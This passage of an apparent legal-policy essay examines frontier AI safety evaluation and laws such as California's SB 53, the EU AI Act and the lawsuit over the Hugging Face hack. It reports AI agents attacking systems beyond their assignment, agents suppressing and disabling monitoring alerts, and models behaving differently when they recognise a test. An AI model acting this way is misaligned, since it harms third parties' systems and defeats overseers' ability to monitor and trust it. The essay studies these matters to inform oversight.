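OpenAI later audited a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. Both benchmarks test coding rather than safety, but coding skill is part of the evidence on whether a model could automate AI research or write attack software. Far fewer people have scrutinised the private tests that developers use for weapons and cyber risks. A court should therefore give some weight to whether a developer audited its own answer keys, particularly on the tasks its model failed.

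The problem is widespread in academic work. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns, Romanou and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences for construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it claims to measure. Many benchmarks used vague or disputed definitions of what they claimed to measure. Only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

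When a test has weak construct validity, a developer can't translate its score into a level of risk. A score of 90 percent on a virology quiz shows that a model has a lot of virology knowledge, but it doesn't show whether the model would help an untrained person carry out laboratory work. Researchers have now tested this directly.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use AI models, and the other had only the internet. Between June and August 2025, both attempted a series of tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from genetic material. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and those judging the results did not know who had used AI.

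In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) completed the whole workflow, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the internet group. With so few successes, the trial could not detect even a fairly large effect. A rough calculation from the counts gives a 95 percent range for the difference from about nine percentage points worse with AI to about six points better. A six-point improvement would nearly double the internet group's completion rate.

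The results on individual tasks suggest a benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and its success rate on growing cells was 68.8 percent, compared with 55.3 percent for the other group. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The result undercuts the inference from quiz scores that models had already made novices dangerous, but it is weak evidence that models don't help. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had. A trial that large would be slow and expensive, and developers have released several generations of models since the summer of 2025. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with a 2026 model.

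Fernhill could cite the trial as a reason not to treat a high quiz score as proof of danger, but it could not responsibly cite the trial as proof that its new model was safe. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who need less help with basic technique and might get more from a model's advice on a hard problem.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model, like a person, may behave better than usual when it detects that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to identify which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Given one example of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would correctly tell them apart about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people.

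Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model recognised the test, although recognition doesn't prove that the model will behave differently. Suppose a model runs 300 tests without misbehaving, which would normally suggest a failure rate below about 1 percent. If it recognised four out of five of those runs as tests and behaved well because of it, only the other 60 would be evidence about ordinary use, and they would suggest only that the failure rate is below about 5 percent.

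A model's ability to detect tests matters more for some risks than others. A filter that blocks dangerous requests works the same way whether or not the underlying model detects a test. A model's tendency to deceive its users is much harder to establish, because a deceptive model would hide that tendency during a test. Developers can make tests more realistic, or examine a model's internal workings for signs that it has detected one, but neither method guarantees an accurate result.

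The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concludes that reliable testing before release has become harder. It reports that models more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, and that pre-release results don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be after release. Lofgren's description of the science still holds, at least for proving that a model is safe.

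### Tests that gave warning

Tests have been more successful at revealing danger. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model can attempt an attack from beginning to end. One range involves a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in three attempts out of ten. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

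With three successes in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent. The simulated network also had no staff defending it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. These limits don't undermine the finding that the model could carry out a long attack by itself, and a developer or a government could act on that finding without knowing the exact rate.

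The institute's later tests also found a change in behaviour between models. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), an early version of OpenAI's Astra carried out an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber filters for the test, so these are not rates for the product that customers use. They are a clear reason to examine the new model's behaviour and the filters before relying on either.

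The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The laboratory trial suggests that those tests may have overstated the help a novice would get. If so, the companies spent money on filters and inconvenienced some legitimate researchers. Those losses are real but small compared with the harm the tests were meant to prevent.

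In each of these cases, a model that completes an attack in a test has shown that it can. A failure is less conclusive, because the testers may have given the model the wrong tools, stopped too early or prompted it poorly, or the model may have held back. Current evaluations are therefore much better at showing that a model has a dangerous capability than at showing that it lacks one, and a legal duty is easier to support if it depends on responding to the dangerous capabilities that evaluations find.

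### Care without certainty

Defenders of an open duty can accept nearly all the evidence above, because reasonable care has never required anyone to know what was unknowable at the time. A developer that used the best available tests, recorded their weaknesses and allowed for them would have met its duty even if a better test later exposed a danger.

This reply refutes the claim that immature science makes compliance impossible, but it doesn't make the duty demanding. If a developer only had to follow customary practice while tests were poor, it could run a few weak evaluations, find nothing and release the model. To prevent that, a court has to treat uncertainty itself as a hazard. When Fernhill can't tell whether its model can shut down a power grid, reasonable care might mean releasing it to a few hundred known customers first, keeping stricter filters, or assuming it has that capability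 until there is better evidence. Engineers follow a similar accepted practice when they use more of a material because they are unsure how strong it is.

Another reply is that duties create demand for better tests. A good evaluation for biological risk benefits every developer, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay for it. If every developer must defend its testing to an auditor, they all need the evaluation and might share its cost. A laboratory trial large enough to detect a doubling would be a sensible joint project.

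Whether this happens depends on what the law rewards. If courts accept any common test, a developer will buy the cheapest one. It will pay for a better test only if relying on a weak one could lose it a lawsuit or delay a release. An open duty therefore improves the science only when someone qualified checks the work, which brings back the problem of expertise. The record of duties imposed early in other fields is better evidence of this than argument.

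### The price of waiting

Wiener's warning about never legislating has gained some official support. In its July 2025 analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared for a sudden jump in capabilities, and might make mitigation impossible. The committee also recognised opposing considerations, and it was considering a much lighter bill.

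Suppose a $10 billion disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, for an expected annual loss of $100 million. If a duty based on today's imperfect tests would prevent one in ten such disasters, it would reduce that expected loss by $10 million a year. Waiting three years for better tests would then cost $30 million in expected harm, minus what the duty would have cost developers.

Suppose that passing a bad test makes developers overconfident, so they drop other precautions and the annual chance of disaster rises to 1.2 percent. The duty then adds $20 million a year to the expected loss, and waiting would have been better. Lawmakers can reduce this danger by letting test results trigger extra protection while still requiring basic security, monitoring and record-keeping from developers who pass.

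Lofgren preferred to gather evidence first. She cited a federal report on models whose weights are freely available. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency, wrote that report, and its *Recommendations* call for the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and act on the evaluations. That is sensible, but developers hold most of the evidence, in test records and incident logs, and have commercial reasons to keep it private. Someone who thinks the science is too young for a duty of care should therefore be especially keen to require developers to keep records and report incidents.

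### The release ban

The replies work well for a duty to test carefully, but not for a ban on releasing a model that poses an "unreasonable risk", which applies however careful the testing was. To know whether such a ban allows a release, a developer has to estimate how likely a critical harm is, and at present it can't defend such an estimate.

The novice trial can show how far short the evidence falls. Suppose that, without AI, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a novice carries out a mass-casualty biological attack in a given year, and that such an attack would cost $100 billion. Suppose also that a model changes the chance of an attack by the same proportion as it changed success on the laboratory tasks.

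| Effect of the model on success | Change in the annual chance | Change in expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 times (low end of the range) | Down 0.26 in 10,000 | Down $2.6 million |
| 1.4 times (central estimate) | Up 0.4 in 10,000 | Up $4 million |
| 2.62 times (high end) | Up 1.62 in 10,000 | Up $16.2 million |

The range includes both a model that makes the world slightly safer and one that adds $16 million a year to expected losses. The trial supplied the most solid number in the calculation, while the starting figure of 1 in 10,000 is a guess. If the real chance is ten times higher or lower, the high-end loss could be $162 million or $1.6 million. Success at laboratory tasks also may not carry over at all to a real attack, which involves obtaining materials, avoiding the police and spreading the agent as well.

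SB 1047 did not define an unreasonable risk, so even a precise estimate of a model's risk would not settle whether that risk was unreasonable. Two sensible developers with the same data could reach opposite decisions, and each could find an expert to defend its choice.

This uncertainty might have protected developers as easily as it hurt them, although critics of the bill usually assumed it would crush them. The Attorney General would normally have had to prove a violation, and with evidence this weak, the state could probably have proved an unreasonable risk only in a flagrant case, such as a model that had completed an attack on a cyber range and went on sale without working safeguards. A cautious company might have held back a useful model for fear of the ban, while a less cautious one released a worse model and relied on the state's difficulty in proving its case.

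If specialists made the decision, they would still have to guess. Under a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act, whose text the Office of Rep. Trahan has published, licensed private verifiers would assess whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards are adequate for "achieving acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A verifier may judge this better than a jury, but "acceptable" raises the same difficulty as "unreasonable", and verifiers would still lack the missing data.

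A narrower ban would fit the evidence better. The law could forbid release when a model has shown a specified dangerous capability in testing and the developer has not put matching safeguards in place and tested them. An outsider could check both conditions from the records. The ban would not cover a model whose danger the tests missed, so the law would also have to require developers to look for dangers properly. Someone other than the developer would need to approve the list of capabilities, since a company choosing its own could set the thresholds so high that the ban would have little effect.

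### Dividing the duty

Some of SB 1047's requirements depended far more on evaluation science than others. The table sorts the main parts of a duty of care by what someone has to find out to judge compliance.

| Part of the duty | What has to be known | Science needed |
|---|---|---|
| Security of the weights | Who can reach and copy them | Little |
| Shutdown | Whether a practice shutdown works | Little |
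| Containment of tests | Whether a model under test can reach the internet, and who is watching | Little |
| Records | Whether another team could repeat the tests | Little |
| Incident reports | What happened and when staff knew | Little |
| Response to a dangerous result | Whether the model succeeded, and what the developer did next | Some |
| Safeguards against misuse | How often determined attackers get through | A good deal |
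| Finding that a capability is absent | Whether the tests would have revealed it | A great deal |
| Judging that remaining risk is acceptable | How likely harm is, how bad it would be, and how much is too much | More than exists |

The first five parts draw on older fields. Security specialists have protected valuable files for decades, and anyone can check whether a supposedly isolated machine is online. The containment failures of 2026 involved open connections and an alert that staff didn't act on, and nobody needed a new benchmark to recognize either problem. Lofgren's objection gives legislators no reason to delay these duties.

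Record-keeping deserves strict enforcement, partly because researchers could use the records to find out which tests had predicted trouble and which had missed it. Under AGORA's text of SB 1047, a developer would have had to keep its test details for as long as the model was available and for five years afterwards. Without such records, the science of evaluation will take longer to mature, and the case for judging anyone by it will stay weak for longer.

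Safeguard evaluation is moderately mature. Testers can measure how often known attacks succeed, and an auditor can check whether a developer tried hard to break its own filters. A court could fairly hold a developer responsible for ignoring published attacks, but it should be much slower to infer carelessness when a new attack succeeds.

For the last two parts of the duty, a law can still require a developer to show its reasoning. While it can still decide not to release the model, the developer would put in writing a number, or at least a range, for the remaining risk. It would also state how uncertain that estimate is, which assumption matters most and what it did because of the uncertainty. Without knowing the true risk, an auditor could then catch a missing scenario, a scoring rule chosen after the results came in, or a claim of safety that rests on 300 runs of ten attacks.

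## How flexible AI laws have worked so far

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required the largest frontier developers to write down how they manage catastrophic risk and follow what they wrote. New York, Illinois and the European Union also leave most methods to developers, and in September 2026 the White House agreed on a voluntary version with six companies. None of these regimes is built around a duty of reasonable care, though the EU's comes close.

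| Regime | Duty of care? | Who writes the content | Who checks | Penalty | Since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | No, a duty to follow one's own framework | The developer | Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | No, similar to SB 53 | The developer, plus any state rules | A new state office and the Attorney General | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | January 2027 |
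| SB 315, Illinois | No, similar to SB 53 | The developer | Independent auditors and the state | Civil penalties | Audits from 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55, EU | Nearly: a duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks | A code of practice, or the developer's own equivalent | European Commission | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
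| White House accord | No legal duty | The companies | An outside auditor and a board committee | None | September 2026 |

### Publish a plan, follow it, report incidents

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must first publish its framework, which has to cover danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and the risk from models the company uses only internally. Before releasing a new model, the company must also publish a report on the model's capabilities, limits and safety assessment results.

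The company sends some information only to the state. Every three months, or on another schedule it proposes, the company gives California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. It must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days, or disclose it within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists these duties and the protections for employees who report dangers.

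A developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about its compliance, fails to report an incident or violates its own framework. Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty. Employees can sue over retaliation, but members of the public can't use the act to sue a developer that hurt them.

The definition of catastrophic risk covers only the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. SB 1047's damage threshold was lower, at $500 million.

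The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53* calls the act a pared-down successor to SB 1047. Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General update key definitions by regulation. Under the final text, the state's Department of Technology recommends changes and the Legislature decides, so updating the definitions as the technology changes requires a new vote.

### A weak framework, faithfully followed

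Suppose Fernhill's published framework requires engineers to complete a short checklist before each test, and they do. The framework doesn't mention the $2 million containment review. A model then escapes and causes $500 million of damage to a power grid.

Fernhill has complied with its framework, so the Attorney General can't fine it under SB 53 for leaving out the review. Fernhill may not have to report the accident, because the damage is below $1 billion and a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Under a duty of reasonable care, a court would ask whether the review was worth its cost, and by the earlier estimate it was.

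If Fernhill had promised the review in its framework and then skipped it, that would be a violation, but the maximum penalty for a single violation is $1 million, half the price of the review. The state might count several violations, and falsely claiming to have done the review would be another. Promising less would still be cheapest for Fernhill. Because the law requires companies to keep their promises but sets no minimum for what they must promise, a careful company's lawyers have a reason to cut anything ambitious from its framework.

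Publicity, however, gives Fernhill a reason to include a containment review in its framework. Customers, journalists and employees can compare the framework with its competitors', and leaving the review out might embarrass the company. The framework could also be evidence in a negligence suit, since SB 53 doesn't make compliance a defence to one.

An early accusation under SB 53 depended on the wording of a company's own framework. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if such a model could also act autonomously over long periods, and called the framework's wording ambiguous. The dispute was about what OpenAI had promised, and SB 53 doesn't require anyone to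 determine whether the model needed the safeguards.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As enacted, it follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services. Large developers must register with this office, which can write further rules, so New York can make its requirements more specific without passing a new law. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

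Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. California's SB 1047 would have required audits from 2026, but SB 53 dropped them. In February 2026, Wiener predicted that audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

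An audit comes closer to testing for reasonable care if the auditor must judge whether a company's framework is adequate, and not only whether the company followed it. Fernhill passes the narrower audit with its checklist, but an auditor judging adequacy has to notice the missing review and decide whether it matters. The narrower audit would still be useful, because outsiders currently have little means of knowing whether a company keeps its promises, though it would do nothing about weak promises.

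### The EU's open duties

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must:

- evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release or use
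- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- provide an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on

These are open duties, and the second is the nearest thing to a general duty of care in any frontier AI law in force. Article 55 doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough, but unlike SB 53, it requires the mitigation itself, so a provider can't comply merely by carrying out a weak plan.

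The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice turns the general duties in Article 55 of the AI Act into specific commitments on risk scenarios, evaluations, security and incident reports. Companies that sign the code may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until official European standards exist. Other companies have the same duties and must show the Commission that they have met them by other adequate means.

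Signing the code gives companies less protection than they might expect. Following it does not create a presumption of conformity, as following an official standard will, and the code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. SB 1047 treated a developer's safety protocol similarly. In practice, signatories benefit because the Commission focuses on whether they are keeping their commitments and takes those commitments into account when it sets fines. It has warned companies that don't sign to expect more requests for information, because it will know less about how they work.

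More than 20 companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. It must therefore rely on the text of Article 55 alone, which provides less certainty than the code.

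### Enforcement in Europe since August 2026

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the act "intentionally or negligently", so carelessness matters under the EU's law even though Article 55 doesn't mention it. The fines are also large enough to affect a provider's decisions. If Fernhill had $10 billion in worldwide turnover, the maximum fine would be $300 million. Avoiding a 1 percent chance of that fine would be worth $3 million, which is more than the containment review costs.

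A request for information is the normal first step, and refusing it or answering falsely can itself lead to a fine. The Commission doesn't have to announce these requests, so a public count would probably be incomplete. No fine of a general-purpose model provider under these powers is publicly known, but four months is too short to conclude much from that, since a contested case would take longer.

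### Models that never reach the market

The AI Act mostly regulates models that a company places on the EU market. It exempts research, testing and development before that point, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and prototyping before release. Article 55 mentions risks from a model's development, so a company may have to account for how it built a model it releases. But the law largely doesn't cover models that a company never releases.

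Critics consider this a serious gap, and the Hugging Face incident, which mainly involved an unreleased research model, supports them. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes two models in the test, only one of them unreleased, so the Commission might still be able to claim authority over the other. It would be odd if the Commission's power to examine the incident depended on which model did the damage, since the companies whose systems the agents entered were no better protected from one than from the other.

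SB 53 handles internal use better on paper. The framework it requires developers to write must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and the required quarterly summaries deal only with internal use. In 2026, the law ran into a different limit.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but it has no legal force or penalties.

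The accord may still have an indirect legal effect. If a company tells the public that an independent auditor checks its controls and none does, a state can sue it for deception under ordinary consumer law. The suit would punish the false statement, so a company could avoid the risk by saying less. No audit under the accord is known to have been published, though the accord was barely two months old at the end of November.

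### The hack that no one had to report

According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state said that the Hugging Face hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The act's list of critical safety incidents explains why. It has four entries:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury
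- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The agents at Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Only the fourth entry could have applied, and it depends on two disputable judgements, one about deception and one about how much the risk rose.

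Wiener told Mission Local that California should have kept the original bill, SB 1047. That bill's reporting rule was broader but would have added little in July, because OpenAI announced the hack the day after it made the connection. The company could have argued that the smaller breaches of May and June fell outside the broader rule too.

A later event may fit SB 53 more closely. In early October, OpenAI reported that its agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This happened during internal use, and the act's fourth entry is about models that get around monitoring. It isn't public whether OpenAI filed a report under the act.

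In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted the law to make developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose confidential information. This is close to a detailed rule, and it would have covered the hack. A large developer's request for such a specific duty is some evidence that the duty was practical. The change would also suit OpenAI, which had already promised to monitor its own tests and would like its competitors to bear the same cost.

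### What reports and frameworks show so far

Nobody outside the state government knows how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services has to publish anonymous, combined figures every year, starting in 2027.

The best available number comes from a lawsuit by the California Attorney General's Office, whose *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI says it has not identified another incident as severe as the Hugging Face incident. Both statements could be true, and together they suggest that many of the 80 were too minor to require reporting under SB 53. If so, the act's reporting system misses the small failures that usually come before a large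 one. If the law had required reports of near misses, the state would have learned of the pattern earlier and without a subpoena.

The evidence from frameworks is also limited. SB 53 has led companies to publish documents. In December 2025, for example, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. SB 53 was already in force when the company dropped its unconditional commitment to pause two months later, but the law did not prevent the change.

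There is also little sign that the frameworks improved containment. SB 53 had applied for more than three months when Anthropic's models first entered other organisations' systems, and for almost seven months when OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face. Both companies tightened their controls after the accidents. Testing might have been worse without the law, but no one has published a comparison that could show this, and one would be hard to make because the act covers nearly every American company that trains these models.

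### California turns to older laws

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident, served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, and sued on 16 November. In announcing the subpoena, his office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

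The complaint's title cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its law of public nuisance, both far older than SB 53. The first bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, while assuring the public that its tests were strictly controlled. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

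Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, identifies the core issues as whether such an incident was foreseeable, whether OpenAI should have taken more precautions, and whether it stonewalled the state's investigation. A court would ask these questions under a duty of reasonable care. California therefore has a case about whether a frontier developer took enough care, even though its Legislature removed that duty from its AI law.

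The complaint also alleges that OpenAI didn't follow its own internal policies. Breaking a published framework would violate SB 53, and the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a violation of another statute as an unlawful business practice. An SB 53 framework could therefore help the state even in a case that doesn't rest mainly on SB 53.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He also cited OpenAI's stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports it had published. Pointing to other labs is a weak defence under *The T.J. Hooper*. The published reports are a stronger defence, though more against the charge of secrecy than the charge of carelessness before July.

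The two sides also dispute how much OpenAI has told the state. The complaint describes the company's response as "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). OpenAI says it has briefed the Attorney General's office several times. Giving briefings is different from handing over documents, which a court can order a company to do.

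California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's business practices, impose civil penalties, and make the company give up profits from the practices the state calls risky, according to Lecher (2026) in *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*. The penalties alone may not be large, because the Unfair Competition Law caps them at $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be at most $200,000. It could be much higher if the court instead counted each customer misled by false statements.

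An order to change testing would matter more than the money. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could require better monitoring of agents, and that the case could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement could keep that account from coming out. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

Other governments are also using general law. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation, and 15 other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its Hugging Face records. Florida's suit over harm to ChatGPT users, filed in June, includes a claim for common-law negligence, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). By contrast, there are no known penalties under SB 53 from the act's first eleven months. The RAISE Act and the Illinois audits can't have led to any yet.

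### Narrow and workable, or paperwork?

Supporters of SB 53 think it works because it is narrow. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, presents SB 53 as a way to ease the choice between legislating too early and too late. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, which later laws can use. On this reading, the act is meant first to produce information, so it would be unfair to judge it by whether it stopped a hack.

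Laws that hold AI developers to their published commitments have fared better politically than laws that require reasonable care. SB 1047, which would have required reasonable care, never took effect. SB 53, which enforces published commitments, did, and New York and Illinois then passed similar laws. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but now describes SB 53 as an "important foundation". A breach of a published commitment is also far easier to prove than a lack of reasonable care, especially while experts can't agree on what a good evaluation looks like.

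Ziosi and colleagues still want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Several people who worked on the report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the incident reports. These jobs give them useful knowledge but also a stake in how the law turns out.

Critics think the act lets companies appear careful when they aren't. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, so enforcement has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New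 York's to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill.

The events of 2026 match much of the prediction about enforcement. The state learned of the Hugging Face hack from the companies' announcements and of the 80 losses of control from its investigation. These incidents don't prove that the frameworks are empty, because a company could have followed a good framework in most of its work and still made a bad mistake in one evaluation.

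But the supporters' case depends on information reaching the state, and the act did worst at providing it. A law that is less strict in order to gather evidence should have collected some about the most discussed AI accident of the year. Lawmakers could fix this without adopting a duty of care, by lowering the reporting threshold to include any unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. The law would stay narrow and give the state more of the information that supporters most want it to collect. Wiener said in February that it was too soon to judge the act's effectiveness, and it is still too soon to judge whether the act makes companies more careful.

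### What Congress could leave standing

A federal law could override all of these state laws. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that discouraged states from regulating AI and pushed for a uniform national policy. An executive order can't cancel a state statute by itself, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

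Congress has so far refused to block state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on them from a budget bill. In November, 36 state attorneys general opposed a similar provision in the annual defence bill, and Congress left it out of the final version. The attorneys general argued that states must be free to use existing laws and develop new ones (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025).

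General laws such as negligence may matter more for a duty of care than statutes written specifically for AI. If Congress overrode only the AI statutes, SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would no longer apply, but negligence, public nuisance and unfair competition law still would. Developers would still have to take ordinary care, but they would no longer have to publish a framework. Courts would therefore have fewer documents to use when judging that care.

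If Congress instead barred states from applying any law to how companies develop AI, Bonta's suit could fail along with SB 53. A duty of care would then exist only if the federal law contained one. For catastrophic risks, the FRONTIER Act would come closest to such a duty, since its verifiers would have to judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. The AI LEAD Act uses the words "reasonable care", but it is about defective products and their users.

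Wiener thinks SB 53 would make a good national standard. If such a law set only minimum requirements, states could add audits or a duty of reasonable care, and courts could still hear negligence claims. But if it barred states from adding to its requirements and also displaced negligence claims, a developer could satisfy American law by writing a weak framework and following it.

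## What open duties achieved in other industries

Frontier AI laws are too new for anyone to know whether they reduce harm, but other industries have longer records. Since 1974, Britain has required employers to keep work reasonably safe, and regulators of offshore oil, data security and house building have tried open duties too. The results range from a steep fall in deaths to billions of dollars in repair costs.

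### British workplaces since 1974

The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires employers to ensure their employees' health, safety and welfare "so far as is reasonably practicable". Employers must also avoid exposing other people to risk, so a company can break the law before anyone gets hurt. Anyone who designs or makes equipment for use at work must carry out the research needed to discover its dangers, which is close to a duty to run safety evaluations.

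An employer decides what is reasonably practicable by weighing the risk against the time, trouble, cost and physical difficulty of reducing it, as East Devon District Council's *Quick Guide Health and safety overview* explains. Since *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), English courts have allowed an employer to leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Hand test would let Fernhill skip a $2 million containment review that would reduce expected harm by only $1.5 million, but the British test would probably require the review.

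The act replaced a patchwork of laws for separate trades, and ministers can add specific regulations to its broad duties, according to SDS Manager's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act (HSWA) 1974 Overview*. The national regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, also issues approved codes of practice. Departing from a code is not an offence, but if prosecutors prove that a company ignored a relevant part of one, the company must show that it met its duty another way. This presumption works against companies that depart from a code, unlike the one in Colorado's AI Act, which protected companies that followed its list, but a company can still use a better method if it can defend that choice.

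Inspectors from HSE and local councils can enter a workplace without waiting for an accident. They can order improvements by a deadline or stop dangerous work at once. Trade unions can also appoint safety representatives, whom employers must consult, so some of the people checking safety are workers who could be injured.

Accidents at work killed 495 workers in 1981, 217 in 2005/06 and 126 in 2025/26, according to HSE's *126 workers died in work-related incidents in 2025/26* (2026). That is a fall of about 75 percent since 1981. Earlier totals are not comparable because they covered only employees. *Reflections on Robens*, History of OSH's review of the reforms after 50 years, reports that fatal and non-fatal injuries fell by 4 to 5 percent a year. Deaths are the more reliable measure. A minister told Parliament that employers were believed to report every fatal injury but to under-report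 others (Hansard, 1988).

Part of the fall came from the shift from mining and manufacturing to lower-risk services, according to the regulator, as quoted in myosh's *UK key workplace safety statistics released by HSE*. Such a shift can greatly reduce the overall death rate without making any job safer. Suppose 10 percent of workers are in an industry with 8 deaths per 100,000 workers a year, close to the current rate in British farming, and the rest are in jobs with a rate of 0.3. If the dangerous industry shrinks to 1 percent of the workforce and both rates stay the same, the overall death rate falls by 65 percent.

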